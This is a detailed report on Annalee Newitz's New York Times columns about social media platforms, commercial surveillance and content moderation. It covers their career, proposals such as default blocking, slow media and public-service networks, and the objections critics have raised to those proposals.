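# Annalee Newitz's New York Times opinion writing on platforms and tech power

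## Who Newitz is and what the Times columns cover

Annalee Newitz (born 1969) is an American journalist and novelist who had begun contributing to the opinion section of the *New York Times* by 2019. Newitz, who uses they/them pronouns, had written about technology for twenty years by then. Their main *Times* column on social media companies, "A Better Internet Is Waiting for Us", came out on 30 November 2019. In it, Newitz traced the faults of social media to the way Silicon Valley does business and looked for alternatives.

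The column is about platforms, which are online services, such as Facebook or Twitter (now X), where users publish to one another under rules the owner sets. The owner writes almost none of what appears there, but it decides who may hold an account, which posts stay up and in what order people see them. A user who dislikes those decisions can do little except leave.

Such decisions matter more because many people use platforms to follow the news and argue about politics. This makes platforms part of the public sphere, the places and media in which people discuss matters of common concern, such as town meetings and newspaper letters pages. Newitz uses the term "public square". In *The singularity is officially over* (2022), an issue of their newsletter The Hypothesis, they described people who had left Twitter for Mastodon, a smaller rival, and were waiting to see "which public square will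 welcome us next". The phrase implies that a company's product is a civic space, and much of the disagreement over Newitz's proposals is about whether that is the right way to see it.

Commercial surveillance is the collection of personal data by companies, usually to target advertising. A platform records what its users read, whom they know and often where they are. From this it infers what each person might buy, and it charges advertisers to reach the most likely customers. Users pay no fee, and few know how much data the company has stored. *Can We Make A Better Social Media World?* (2019), the news digest ArtsJournal's summary of Newitz's column, quotes the complaint that tech companies "want to grab a ton of private data from their customers".

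Newitz also uses the word "surveillance" more broadly. *Mercenaries and subversives in the gender war* (2021), another issue of the newsletter, applies it to a Texas law that lets private citizens sue anyone who helps a person get an abortion after about six weeks of pregnancy, and win $10,000 or more. This surveillance involves no advertising and is carried out by neighbours, whom the state has given a reason to watch.

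### Career before the Times

Newitz completed a doctorate in English and American Studies at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1998. The dissertation was about monsters, psychopaths and capitalism in twentieth-century American popular culture, and Newitz later turned it into the book *Pretend We're Dead* (2006). Newitz's interest in what business does to people predates the journalism on social media.

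In 1999 the weekly paper *Metro Silicon Valley* invited Newitz to write a column. The column, Techsploitation, ran in various publications until 2008. During those nine years the dot-com boom collapsed, and Facebook (2004) and Twitter (2006) were founded, so Newitz was criticizing the technology industry before the companies at issue in 2019 existed. From 2000 to 2004 they were also culture editor of the *San Francisco Bay Guardian*, an alternative weekly.

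Newitz also held two posts in advocacy. From 2004 to 2005 they were a policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a San Francisco nonprofit that campaigns and litigates for online civil liberties, including privacy. From 2007 to 2009 they sat on the board of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an association whose members worried about computers' effects on society and, in its early days, their military uses. Years later EFF interviewed Newitz about topics including whether a different approach to physical and intellectual property could make for a more just future. This background is relevant to the 2019 column because Newitz already had a position on data collection and had worked for an organisation that advocates that position.

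In January 2008 Newitz became the founding editor-in-chief of io9, a blog on science and science fiction that Gawker Media, a New York publisher of blogs, had asked them to start. When the company folded io9 into Gizmodo, its technology blog, in 2015, Newitz took over the combined site. They left that November to become tech culture editor at the technology site Ars Technica. Gawker's blogs depended on advertising, so Newitz had spent several years running publications that needed online traffic to cover their costs. Unlike Facebook, Gawker paid writers and was accountable for what they published, but both companies were under pressure to hold readers' attention.

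Newitz's first novel, *Autonomous*, appeared in 2017, and the second, *The Future of Another Timeline*, came out in September 2019, about two months before the Times column. Its heroes are time travellers fighting over reproductive rights. In the 2021 newsletter, Newitz recalled that by the time the novel was published, far-right activists were plainly carrying their fight from Reddit's discussion boards into Congress. The novel and the column therefore reflect, to some extent, the same worry that what happens on platforms affects life outside them.

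### The role at the Times

A contributing opinion writer writes for the paper's opinion section on a continuing basis but is not a full-time columnist. In October 2013 the Times took on 29 such writers, from countries including Egypt, Bangladesh and Poland, to supply monthly columns, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *The New York Times expands its international opinion section* (2013). In January 2018 it named four contributing writers and gave each a field. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, was assigned foreign policy, and Justin Gillis, a former Times reporter, was assigned the environment, according to Leadership Connect's *New York Times Announces New Op-Ed Contributors* (2018).

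Staff columnists rank above contributors. When Michelle Goldberg moved up from regular contributor to columnist, HuffPost called a full-time column at the Times "one of the most prestigious perches in journalism". Guest essayists, whose pieces were formerly called op-eds, have the loosest attachment to the paper. The Times explains in *New York Times Opinion Guest Essays* that it wants these pieces from people who are not journalists and who often have no connection with the paper. Newitz, a career journalist who wrote for the section more than once, fits neither group.

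The line between columnists and other opinion writers was blurry, especially in technology. In late 2018 the heads of the opinion section told staff about a "growing team of experts on technology" that included Kara Swisher and Sarah Jeong, and said that Farhad Manjoo was about to join. Hmm Daily, in *Who Is a New York Times Opinion Columnist* (2018), pointed out that the experts already on the team were missing from the website's menu of columnists, although Swisher had her own page of columns. Newitz arrived during this expansion. This report therefore uses "column" for any signed opinion piece by Newitz, whether or not it had a fixed slot or regular schedule.

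The best evidence for when Newitz held the role comes from the short biographies that magazines, publishers and conferences print, which can be put in order by the books they mention. The earliest, the *Annalee Newitz* author page of the science fiction podcast Escape Pod, describes Newitz as a contributor to the Times opinion section and lists *The Future of Another Timeline* as forthcoming in September 2019. It also refers to Newitz as "they", a pronoun Newitz has used since 2019. Unless someone revised the page later, it dates from roughly the first eight months of that year, so Newitz had the role by then.

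The formal title "contributing opinion writer" appears a little later. Newitz probably held it from 2019 or 2020 into at least 2021, judging by the books listed on two pages that use it. InfoconDB's *Annalee Newitz*, a conference speaker's page, includes the 2019 novel but not *Four Lost Cities*, Newitz's 2021 book on ancient urban life. Alta's *Annalee Newitz*, a magazine contributor's page, includes *Four Lost Cities* but not *The Terraformers*, the novel published in January 2023.

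Later biographies are less specific. Uncanny Magazine's *Annalee Newitz*, which lists *The Terraformers*, describes Newitz only as "a writer for the New York Times and elsewhere". Newitz's own website, in text from 2025 or later, uses the same phrase in one biography and "freelance science journalist" in a longer one, which lists the Times among several outlets. The most likely explanation is that the opinion appointment lapsed between 2021 and 2023 and Newitz remained free to write for the paper, though the biographies may have been shortened for other reasons.

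Recent biographies differ on whether Newitz still writes for the Times. Nerds of Feather's *Six Books with Annalee Newitz*, an interview dated 25 September 2026, introduces them in the present tense as a writer for the paper. Convergence's *Annalee Newitz*, an undated contributor page at a political magazine, describes Newitz as "previously" a contributor to the Times. That page cannot be very old, because it mentions *We Will Rise Again*, an anthology of stories and essays about protest that Newitz edited with Karen Lord and Malka Older and that won a Locus Award in 2026.

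The September interview's date counts for less than it seems to, because the introduction appears to be a stock paragraph that nobody had updated. It matches the publisher's text in Tor Publishing Group's *Annalee Newitz* almost word for word and omits the editorship of the revived science fiction magazine *Starlog*, which Newitz had announced in June. The Convergence text departs from the stock wording and puts Newitz's podcast, *Our Opinions Are Correct*, in the past, which suggests that somebody revised it. The Times role is more likely over than not, but the Convergence page is weak evidence because it is undated, and Newitz could still sell the paper another article as a freelancer.

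### The columns on platforms and tech power

Two Times columns by Newitz deal with platforms and the power of technology companies:

- "A Better Internet Is Waiting for Us", 30 November 2019. Its subject is what has gone wrong with social media and what might replace it.
- "We Forgot About the Most Important Job on the Internet", March 2020. Its subject is content moderators, the people who decide which posts and accounts stay on a platform and who enforce those decisions.

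ArtsJournal, which linked to the 2019 column two days after it appeared, is the source for its date. Byteside's newsletter *A better internet* (2019) gives the column's title and author. It recommended the column that December and took from it the question of how to "put humans back at the core of the digital world". ArtsJournal's notice is about business practice and data, while Byteside's editor was more interested in the invitation to imagine another internet. The column covers both, and a reader could accept Newitz's account of the data business and still doubt that anyone will build the alternative.

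A library database lists the 2020 column under a shorter headline, *The Most Important Job on the Internet*, and dates it 15 March. Its summary describes moderators as essential gatekeepers and compares them to greeters, paramedics and teachers, among others. The record omits the author's name, so Newitz's authorship is less well documented for this column than for the earlier one.

A third Times piece covers internet fandom. In September 2021 Newitz told newsletter subscribers that they had recently written for the paper about how fandom was changing popular culture, "mostly for the better". Fans organise on platforms, but the article was evidently a fairly cheerful one about what users do there, so it does not belong on a list of columns about corporate power. It does count against the idea that Newitz simply dislikes life online.

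Two pieces out of three are too small a sample to support a percentage. Newitz also wrote for the Times on other subjects, and platforms and tech power were probably one of several. Recalling the abuse that followed some of their Times articles, Newitz mentioned strangers calling them a disgrace to science, to science fiction or to "whatever other thing I was writing about". The complaint doesn't list Newitz's subjects, but it is consistent with a wide range.

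The abuse is also relevant to the subject because it reached Newitz through a platform. In the 2022 newsletter, Newitz described crowds on Twitter seizing on something they had written for the Times and replying with antisemitic and misogynist insults, while other users clicked to show approval. In the same issue, Newitz recalled a pleasant exchange on Twitter in which the novelist Ken MacLeod objected to their use of the word "technocracy" in a magazine column, and Newitz decided that he was right. Newitz had therefore received both abuse and useful criticism on a platform, but a writer with a national byline is an unusual user, so their experience is little evidence of how often ordinary users receive either.

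This account draws on published discussions of the columns and on Newitz's other writing, which is extensive and continues well past 2019. Newitz describes The Hypothesis as a mix of science news, history and "evidence-based speculation", and it covers platforms repeatedly. In a monthly *New Scientist* column, Newitz discussed in 2021 whether social media should carry a health warning. In *The Atlantic*, Newitz presented Mastodon and Bluesky as part of a rise in federated networks, which are social networks made of separately run servers that exchange posts. In *I prefer not to admire problems*, the newsletter issue that announced the *Atlantic* article, they compared the changes in today's media with the debates over federalism in the early United States.

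## What Newitz says is wrong with social media companies

In the 2019 column, Newitz blames the state of social media on how companies do business. "The issue isn't technical", Newitz writes in a passage quoted by ArtsJournal. Newitz says companies collect private data "without telling anyone why they need it" and calls this "bad design for users". Companies can change their designs, so this criticism is compatible with a better internet built from much the same technology.

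Erika Hall, co-founder of the design firm Mule, told Newitz that social media companies are "ad networks parasitic on human connection". Simanaitis (2019) repeats the remark in *Better Social Media Part 1*, the first of two blog posts about the column. People join a platform to be near their friends, but advertising gives the company a reason to collect data it doesn't need to connect them, and little reason to explain why.

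Newitz also objects to how easy platforms make it to contact their users. Newitz accepts that this was the great novelty of Facebook and Twitter, but writes that it meant "any government or advertiser could do the same", a line that Freethought Blogs' *The perfect social medium* (2019) quotes with approval. An old classmate can find a user by name, but so can a stranger with a grudge or a campaign with a message to spread. Data collection makes this more dangerous because it helps senders work out whom to approach and what might influence them.

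In the column, Siva Vaidhyanathan, a professor at the University of Virginia, told Newitz to expect a showdown between Facebook, which then had 2.4 billion users, and China's WeChat, which had more than a billion. WeChat's users had no expectation of privacy, and Facebook might adopt WeChat's values to compete in China. That was a guess about one company, but there is better support for the general point that corporate surveillance can help authoritarian governments. The *Journal of Democracy* essay *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* describes companies' for-profit surveillance as "a valuable proxy for authoritarian control", since a government that can get a company's records has less need to compile its own.

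### How surveillance damages the public sphere

Newitz connects private data to public debate by comparing platforms with physical places. In real life, they write, "we have more control over who will come into our private lives", and we look for information instead of having it "jammed into our faces without context or consent" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2019, *Better Social Media Part 2*). Someone at a town meeting can see who is speaking and who else is listening. On a platform, people struggle to tell "where public information is coming from, and where their personal information is going", according to a passage of the column discussed in richard1's forum thread, *A Better Internet Is Waiting for Us*.

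Newitz also argues that social media splits up its audience. Technology executives like to describe their services as a public square, but Newitz rejects the comparison in the column. They liken a public square to the network television of the 1970s, on which a single speaker could reach the whole audience, while social media resembles "millions of karaoke boxes running in parallel". If each group sees different material, people have nothing in common to argue about. MetaFilter's *Nothing lasts forever* (2019), a long reader discussion of the column, preserves the karaoke passage. Newitz used the phrase "public square" again in 2022, but to describe what a platform ought to be.

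In April 2019, Newitz and fellow science fiction writer Charlie Jane Anders discussed "why social media must die" in *Episode 30* of their podcast. Newitz said early networks such as Usenet and Friendster made little or no lasting money. In Newitz's account, once companies learned to profit from advertisements, their goal changed from attracting members to "engagement", which meant keeping people clicking so that they would see more ads. Newitz contrasted this with Slashdot, an early online community that existed to link to other sites, which was a poor way to make money "because everybody keeps leaving".

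The Slashdot comparison has held up well. In *Social media is dead, you just haven't noticed*, Muir (2025) estimates that a link posted to X reaches only 1 or 2% of the poster's followers, because X's ranking system demotes links that might take people away from its ads.

The pursuit of engagement also changed the news. Newitz argues that during the 2016 US election, propagandists took advantage of Facebook's tendency to spread whatever people would click on, and invented stories appeared alongside reports from the *Washington Post*. This confused readers who were used to trusting what came from a familiar source.

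In the column, as its readers quote it, Newitz puts the secret collection of data first. On the podcast, Newitz says the amount of information people put online matters less than how companies organise and display it, "and how little control we have over that". Evidence for one complaint doesn't establish the other, because a company could stop collecting personal data and still promote the posts that draw the angriest replies, or it could keep detailed files on everyone and show posts in the order they were written.

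### Abuse, owners and artificial intelligence

The abuse that followed some of Newitz's *Times* articles shows the harm that easy contact can do. In the November 2022 issue of The Hypothesis, Newitz recalled leaving Twitter "shaken, disturbed, and angry", with a sense of public humiliation that grew as hearts, Twitter's sign of approval, piled up on the insults. Hearts let bystanders join an attack without consequences for themselves and make the attack look popular. Newitz wrote that every chance to talk to someone interesting came with ten chances for strangers to "hurt and shame you", though the ratio is a figure of speech. The episode supports the complaint about contact much more than the complaint about surveillance, because it has no obvious connection with advertisers' data.

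Ken MacLeod's objection concerned a *New Scientist* column, excerpted in the newsletter, about the singularity, a hypothetical event in which technology advances so fast that it transforms humanity. Newitz thought the idea had aged badly. They found a better guide in *The Peripheral*, a television series based on William Gibson's 2014 novel, in which the rich of a ruined future meddle with people in the past for amusement. Artificial intelligence, Newitz wrote, will "make a small number of pseudo-monarchs very rich" and turn everyone else into "their playthings". Newitz draws this forecast from fiction and offers no economic evidence for it, so it is best read as a warning about who will own the technology.

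Newitz wrote that cyberpunk, the branch of science fiction about hackers and corporate dystopias, imagined a world based on "technocracy". MacLeod replied that technocrats were more like the heroes of earlier science fiction, the men of the military-industrial complex, who wanted the opposite of what cyberpunk's antiheroes wanted. Newitz agreed and suggested "techno-oligarchy" or "anarcho-capitalism" instead.

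The new words fit Newitz's argument better, because technocracy means rule by experts and Newitz had wanted more experts. On the 2019 podcast they called Facebook "a brilliantly designed antisocial nightmare" planned by people who understood only software, and they wanted sociologists, political scientists and perhaps a thousand specialists in democracy to help. Oligarchy means rule by a few, usually the rich, which is closer to what worries Newitz. In an interview with EFF, their former employer, they spoke of "despots controlling our speech" and imagined a future in which the public owned social media.

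After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, Newitz described him as a despot. In *The Myth of Free Speech*, Newitz and Anders consider why technology executives are so fond of George Orwell's *1984*. Silicon Valley wanted to defeat Big Brother, Newitz says, "but instead they built the telescreen", the device in the novel that watches people while it broadcasts to them. The comparison suits social media companies because they collect data and distribute messages through the same screen. It is weaker on compulsion, because social media users can close their accounts, while Orwell's characters cannot opt out and the state can torture them.

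In the Orwell episode, Newitz also points out that users have no legal right to speak on a privately owned platform, so the executives are appealing to an ideal of free speech. Newitz argues that this ideal leaves out the listener. A person threatened by a crowd can keep posting but is hardly free, because freedom includes "freedom from abuse". Newitz accuses Musk of welcoming hate speech while forbidding the word "cisgender" and banning people who disagree with him.

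This charge doesn't depend on advertising. If it is right, the problem is one man's control of a network, and Musk could run Twitter the same way even if its users paid for everything. Since 2019, Newitz's criticism had expanded from a way of making money to the private power it had helped create.

### Users, politics or weak law

Many readers of the column thought Newitz had blamed the wrong thing. One MetaFilter commenter complained of "tech solutions for social problems" and said that nothing would improve until people cared about the strangers reading their words. A commenter at Freethought Blogs argued that Facebook became what it is "because it's exactly what most people want it to be". On this view, Facebook found that people wanted gossip and outrage and supplied them, and a different business would have to do the same or lose its customers.

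Newitz's own newsletter has some of the best evidence for this objection. Mastodon, which Newitz moved to in 2022, does not rely on advertising. Yet Newitz reported that Nazis, propaganda and a lack of moderation tools were even worse problems there than on Twitter, crediting the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein among others. They also noted that Twitter had employed more than 7,000 people and 5,000 contractors, which Mastodon could not match. If hatred spreads without ads, advertising cannot be its only cause, and advertising revenue may even pay for some of the staff who limit it.

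People online needed protection from one another before Facebook existed. The podcast includes a clip of Bruce Ableson, who built the comment system for Open Diary, an early journaling site, on the site's second night. He apologises for it and says privacy controls followed soon afterwards.

Recent research gives the objection more weight. *RIP social media. What comes next is messy*, a news report, describes Petter Törnberg's research at the University of Amsterdam on the harms of partisan echo chambers, a small elite's hold on attention, and the amplification of the most divisive voices. Törnberg found that none of the many changes proposed for platforms was likely to fix these problems. In *Signal boost autumn 2025*, ncase (2025) summed up a study with the words "It's probably not the algorithm's fault, we just suck" and noted that the study contradicted a common belief among researchers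 that ranking systems breed extremism by rewarding anger.

These findings weaken Newitz's podcast argument about engagement more than they weaken the column's complaint about data. A company that takes private information without explanation has wronged its users even if it did not make their politics more bitter.

Newitz argues that a platform helps determine how its users behave. On the 2019 podcast they said that companies encourage people to do things that are not "necessarily natural", such as clicking and sharing, and then take a share as proof that somebody liked a post. For example, the people who clicked the hearts on the abusive tweets were responsible for doing so, but Twitter had provided the button and displayed the number of likes. This reasonably explains how design makes cruelty worse, but it doesn't explain where the cruelty comes from. The trouble on Mastodon suggests that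 users bring much of it with them.

A related objection is that replacing advertising with subscriptions wouldn't end surveillance. The education blogger Stephen Downes writes, "Services you pay for spy on you too", and a MetaFilter reader remarked that a paid service simply has one more source of revenue. Newitz's complaint that companies take data without saying why also applies to paid services, so Hall's phrase about "ad networks" describes only part of the industry.

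Other critics blame politics first. The textbook chapter *Theorizing the Future* attributes the public sphere's underlying problem to "passion" rather than technology. Newitz moved partly toward this view. In the 2022 newsletter they wrote that "business realities and political catastrophes" had together undermined Twitter's promise. Their 2024 book, *Stories Are Weapons*, is about psychological warfare, the use of words and images to frighten or confuse an enemy. In *A History Of Turning Minds Into Battlegrounds*, an excerpt from the book, Newitz traces the American version to the nineteenth-century wars against Indigenous nations, when disinformation spread through newspapers and novels rather than social media.

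The book still gives platforms a large role, because advertising and propaganda use the same methods. An army instructor taught Newitz to make "products" for "target audiences", as in an advertising campaign. Before the 2016 election, Newitz writes, Russian operatives used Facebook to reach more than 126 million Americans with targeted ads, posts and memes, partly to discourage Black people from voting. That figure doesn't measure how many people changed their minds or stayed at home. Newitz concedes that the psychological damage is "impossible to measure, impossible to prove", so it is also impossible to say how much of it Facebook caused.

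The Orwell episode discusses a harder version of the political objection. Some historians of free speech use the term "Weimar fallacy" for the belief that Germany could have stopped the Nazis by silencing them. If censorship cannot stop such a movement, perhaps better platforms cannot either. Anders replied that destructive movements have to organise and spread their ideas, and that social media has made both easier. That is plausible, even if platforms only speed up a movement that has other causes. The political scientist Henry Farrell describes a subtler effect in *The Silicon Valley canon and malformed publics*. He argues that people learn what "the public" thinks through social media, which distorts the picture and makes democracies worse at solving problems.

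The legal objection, that companies did what the law allowed, is the easiest to reconcile with Newitz's view. Stanger (2024), in *The First Amendment Meets the Virtual Public Square*, blames Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post, and wants Congress to repeal it. On the Tanner Humanities Center's *Enshittification* podcast, the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow ties the loss of privacy to "unchecked commercial surveillance" and discusses how conservative legal scholars reshaped antitrust law.

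Newitz largely agrees. In April 2019 they welcomed a California law that let consumers find out what data companies held about them and forbid its sale. Newitz also saw Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal to separate platforms from content as a sign that people wanted regulation, though they expected it to be hard to write into law. When Anders called companies' claim to be mere platforms "an increasingly bogus rationalization", Newitz said, "It really is." Companies collected so much data because their advertising business gave them a reason to and weak laws allowed it.

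### Whether Facebook and Twitter were "imploding"

Newitz also wrote in the column that "Facebook and Twitter are slowly imploding" and that no social network lasts forever. They seem to have expected more than the usual replacement of one company by another. On the podcast, Newitz and Anders had wondered whether "literally, all social media just goes away", as Newitz put it.

Seven years later, Facebook and Twitter, now called X, are still running, but recent figures show people are less active on them. Noema's September 2025 essay *The Last Days Of Social Media* puts average engagement with posts on Facebook and X at 0.15%, or about three reactions for every 2,000 people counted. Muir cites research in which a third of social media users said they were posting less on their favourite platform than a year earlier.

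These numbers measure activity, not audience size, and Muir observes that the companies are "cagey about reporting any decline". Engagement per post can also fall because there are more posts, and Noema describes a flood of low-effort material, some of it made with AI. A person who has stopped posting may still scroll for an hour a day, so the figures are consistent with a network that has kept its audience even though its users talk to each other much less.

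boyd (2026), in *Where Has Social Media Gone?*, describes that change. danah boyd, who has long studied social media, found that her students had never known it without recommended content and endless scrolling. They had missed the period when people used it mainly to share things with friends, and boyd now calls it "parasocial media", after the one-sided attachment that audiences feel to celebrities. This is close to what Hall's remark about parasites would lead one to expect, since advertising has survived while the human connection has shrunk. It is a long way from an implosion.

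World of Weird Things' *The prophets of social media's demise* (2025) argues that social media is "not on its deathbed yet" because of network effects: a service becomes more useful as more people join it, and users find their friends, favourite celebrities and politicians all there. Doctorow (2023), in *Social Quitting*, points out that the process can also reverse, with each departure making the next one easier. People put off leaving mainly because they would lose the friends, relatives and customers who stay behind. Newitz felt this in 2022, when the pleasant exchange with MacLeod made them regret "the imminent loss of Twitter". A business that depends on human connection can also use it to keep its users, so Newitz's diagnosis gave a reason to expect Facebook and Twitter to last.

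## The remedies Newitz proposed and the objections to them

Most of the remedies in the 2019 column come from people Newitz interviewed. The novelist John Scalzi wanted users to choose everything they see. Erika Hall thought online spaces could borrow from physical ones, and Safiya Umoja Noble, a professor at UCLA, wanted social media to slow down. Newitz added some ideas about how to pay for these changes. Three years later, in the newsletter, Newitz made the stronger claim that a public square should not be a business at all.

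### Starting with everyone blocked

Scalzi called for "an intense emphasis on the value of curation", which means users choosing what they see instead of leaving the choice to a platform's ranking system. In a passage that Simanaitis quotes, Newitz explains that a profile would begin "with everything and everyone blocked by default", and the user would choose whom to let in. Newitz calls this "a first line of defense" against viral falsehoods and mobs of strangers or bots.

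A woman who joined such a network would at first see no posts, suggested accounts or messages. She could add a local newspaper, an old friend and her sister, but she would have to know already that they were on the network, because it recommends nobody. The newspaper would presumably accept every reader, but her sister's profile, like her own, would have started out blocked, so her sister would have to admit her before they could talk.

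It is unclear how the sister would find out that someone is waiting. If the network delivers contact requests, strangers can send them too, which leaves a gap in the block. One of Simanaitis's readers dropped LinkedIn for a while because so many strangers sent him "friend" requests. Without such requests, the sisters would have to arrange the connection by phone or in person, and strangers could meet only through a mutual friend or in a group they had both joined.

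Newitz's time on Twitter shows what this would gain and lose. Newitz would not have received the insults from strangers. The exchange with Ken MacLeod would probably still have happened, because he was one of their favourite authors and Newitz would have let him in. But Newitz also went there to read Black Twitter and Science Twitter, the loose communities of Black users and of scientists, and newcomers find such communities by coming across people they have never heard of.

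One blogger who quoted the proposal replied, "Where I come from we call that an 'RSS client.'" An RSS client is a program that starts out empty and fetches new items only from websites its user has picked, so strangers cannot add anything to it. RSS dates from 1999, so this way of reading was twenty years old when Scalzi suggested it.

RSS carries material only from publisher to reader, and a blogger with an open feed cannot choose who subscribes. Scalzi's rule would cover people as well as publications and govern who may speak to a user. It would also make the closed setting the default for everybody. People tend to leave settings as they find them, so a default protects many users who would never look for a special program.

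The blogger's reply still points to a problem with demand. RSS offered free curation for years, but most people went to Facebook and Twitter instead. When Google closed its RSS client in 2013, it said that use had declined. Scalzi expected that people who had grown up online would instead be "internet pessimists and realists" who cared where their news came from. A commenter in the MetaFilter discussion doubted this, writing that some children raised on television had learned to distrust it but more had simply enjoyed it, and that "added burdens aren't a big selling point".

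Newitz predicted "a rich market" for apps and devices that would ease the burden of curating what and whom people see. But a company that does the choosing for millions of people acquires some of the power that Newitz wanted to take away from platforms.

Privacy settings on existing platforms also weaken the case for user control. On the 2019 podcast with Anders, Newitz described Facebook's controls over who sees what as "Byzantine" and said that "none of it really works". A single rule that blocks everyone is at least simpler. In the same episode, Newitz admired a much more demanding system from Hannu Rajaniemi's novel *The Quantum Thief*, in which people negotiate, each time they meet, over who may remember the conversation and for how long. Newitz offered it as the kind of thought experiment they wanted more of. Unlike blocking, it limits what an admitted friend can later do with what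 they have learned.

Another MetaFilter reader thought the proposal resembled how Twitter and Facebook started. Early users of both saw mainly posts from people they had chosen, and the companies added recommendations later. If that is right, the default needs some protection from an owner who would profit by changing it. The same reader thought blocking would do nothing about echo chambers. It might well make them worse, since users who must approve every source can easily approve only those they agree with.

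The most heated objection in that discussion was that blocking hides abuse without stopping it. A commenter compared online hate to toxic waste, which keeps doing harm whether or not anyone can see it. A Mastodon user replied that hate does much of its damage by reaching its targets "while all their friends look on and cheer" and by reaching possible recruits, both of which blocking interferes with.

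They were partly talking about different harms. Blocking protects a person from a mob that wants to shout at them, which is the abuse Newitz knew best. It does little against a group that plans an attack in private, or a rumour forwarded by a trusted relative.

### Sidewalks and slow media

Newitz also wanted to rebuild the public sphere. In the column, they recommend learning from "billion-dollar social experiments like Facebook" and from marginalised communities such as Black Twitter, and call for private spaces "curated by people we know and trust". Hall pointed out that people have "centuries of experience designing real-life spaces where people gather safely", and Newitz suggested digital versions of town halls, concert venues and "pedestrian-friendly sidewalks".

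A concert venue has a door, a capacity limit and staff who can throw people out. A sidewalk has none of these, and it is useful because strangers can pass one another without asking permission. A network where everyone starts out blocked is more like a private house. Newitz's plan therefore needs at least two settings, a closed one for personal life and an open one for public discussion, and the open one still needs a way to deal with people who behave badly.

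The column's main suggestion for that is Noble's "slow media". A delay before posts appeared would give human moderators or curators time to review them. These reviewers could stop a conspiracy theory before it led to harassment, check facts with the person posting, or confirm that someone in a photograph had agreed to its use. Newitz compared the reviewers to "old-fashioned newspaper editors" and wrote that the approach "puts humans back in control".

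Slow media would need a very large number of reviewers. If a million people each posted once a day and a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each post, the work would take more than 8,300 hours a day, or over 1,000 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. At the same rate, the 2.4 billion users Facebook had in 2019 would need about 2.5 million reviewers, and 30 seconds is not long enough to check a fact. Slow media is feasible only if people post far less or the networks are much smaller.

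Moderating content can also harm the people who do it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) spoke to around 100 moderators and other safety workers in 12 countries over two and a half years. They described high demands, low wages and insecure jobs, and most often raised the effect on their mental health. Many worked for outsourcing companies, which let the platforms distance themselves from the workers. Comparing such a job to a newspaper editor's makes it sound better than it is. Under slow media, reviewers would need far better pay and treatment than they get from the platforms, which would add to the cost.

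A MetaFilter commenter argued that if staff check every post, "the site owners' personal ideology controls all content on the site", and marginalised groups often lose. This objection is awkward for Newitz, who wanted to learn from Black Twitter. That community grew up on a service that did not require approval before posts appeared, and editors might not have understood or welcomed much of what made it valuable.

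Another reader liked the idea of slowing posts down and suggested doing it without reviewers. A tweet would take one second per follower to send, so a message to 100 people would go out in under two minutes and a message to 100,000 would take more than a day. The reader also proposed limiting each account to about a thousand friends or followers. Nobody's ideology would decide what went out, and the delay would mainly affect people with large audiences. But the delay would apply equally to lies and to true, urgent news, so a city government's flood warning could arrive too late.

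### Owning the data and paying the bills

Some readers thought the column was too vague and offered their own plans. A MetaFilter commenter who had called its first half "full of fluff" proposed that people pay for email and social networks, that the law treat personal data as the property of the person it describes, and that universities and national libraries build a nonprofit search engine to compete with Google.

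The California law that Newitz welcomed in 2019 let people forbid the sale of their data but not its collection. Data ownership would let them refuse both. But much of the information on a social network, such as a group photograph or a list of friends, concerns several people and has no single owner. A platform could also still make users sign over their rights as a condition of joining.

The nonprofit search engine is in one respect more promising than a new social network. People can switch search engines without persuading their friends to do the same, so a good one could grow one user at a time. It would remove advertising from an important part of the internet, but it would do little about harassment or the quality of debate on Facebook.

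Readers argued most sharply over charging people to use a social network. One summarized the idea as "No poors allowed". The commenter who had proposed it answered that many people already paid for Netflix and Spotify, and that a social network would cost only a few dollars a month. But a social network, unlike Netflix, is less useful to a subscriber whose friends don't join. Another reader similarly argued that a bad service most people can join will beat a good one that many cannot. That reader thought taxes might be the only workable alternative to advertising.

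### A public broadcaster for social media

The column had already mentioned public-service social media, saying that "Crowdfunding could create a public broadcasting version" and listing this with the market for curation apps as a possible source of income. In the November 2022 issue of The Hypothesis, after Elon Musk had bought Twitter, Newitz argued for the idea on principle: "A public square should not be a for-profit enterprise." Newitz was "still holding out hope" for a network run like the American public broadcasters NPR and PBS, or like Canada's CBC, and suggested that a nonprofit like Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, might run Twitter instead.

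In the interview with EFF, Newitz presented publicly owned social media as a distant goal, one example of how a struggle might turn out in a story that could take a hundred or a thousand years to tell. They also hoped that "either a government or a community organization" would meet basic needs, and that this could extend to online information.

The CBC belongs to the Canadian state. NPR and PBS are private nonprofits whose stations have received public money, and Wikimedia relies mostly on donations. A social network could follow any of these models, but the choice matters a great deal because each is vulnerable in a different way.

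Events in the United States since 2025 show the risk of relying on government money. In May of that year President Trump signed an order to end federal funding for NPR and PBS, which he accused of bias. In July Congress took back about $1.1 billion it had already approved for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed federal money to stations. The corporation announced in August that it would close. NPR and PBS had other income and stayed on the air, but many small local stations had depended much more heavily on the grants.

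A public social network would be an easier target than a public broadcaster, whose staff choose its programmes, because some of the posts from its millions of users would always enrage a legislator. Politicians could threaten its budget over a single post. Donations would protect it from that threat, and Wikimedia runs a very large website on them. However, unpaid volunteers write and police Wikipedia, and they share the task of producing an encyclopedia, with agreed rules about evidence. Users of a social network have no such common task to help them settle arguments.

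If a US federal agency ran a social network, the First Amendment would bind it. The agency could not ban users for disagreeing with its director, which would address one of Newitz's complaints about Musk. But it also could not remove most hate speech, because most hate speech is legal. Newitz wants freedom from abuse as well as freedom to speak, so a private nonprofit suits their aims better, though it would still have to pay its moderators.

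### Breaking up companies or replacing them

The technology writer Ben Tarnoff makes a broader case for public ownership in his book *Internet for the People* (2022). He traces the internet's faults to its privatisation and wants public or cooperative ownership of both the platforms and the networks that carry data. He thinks splitting up the large companies is not enough, because the smaller ones would still have to put profit first. One of his examples of public ownership is Chattanooga, Tennessee, where the city's own electric utility sells fast broadband.

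Chattanooga's city-run broadband is good evidence that a public body can run part of the internet, but weaker evidence about social media. A household with the city's broadband can reach every website even if none of its neighbours subscribe, while someone who joins a city-run social network can reach only the other people who joined.

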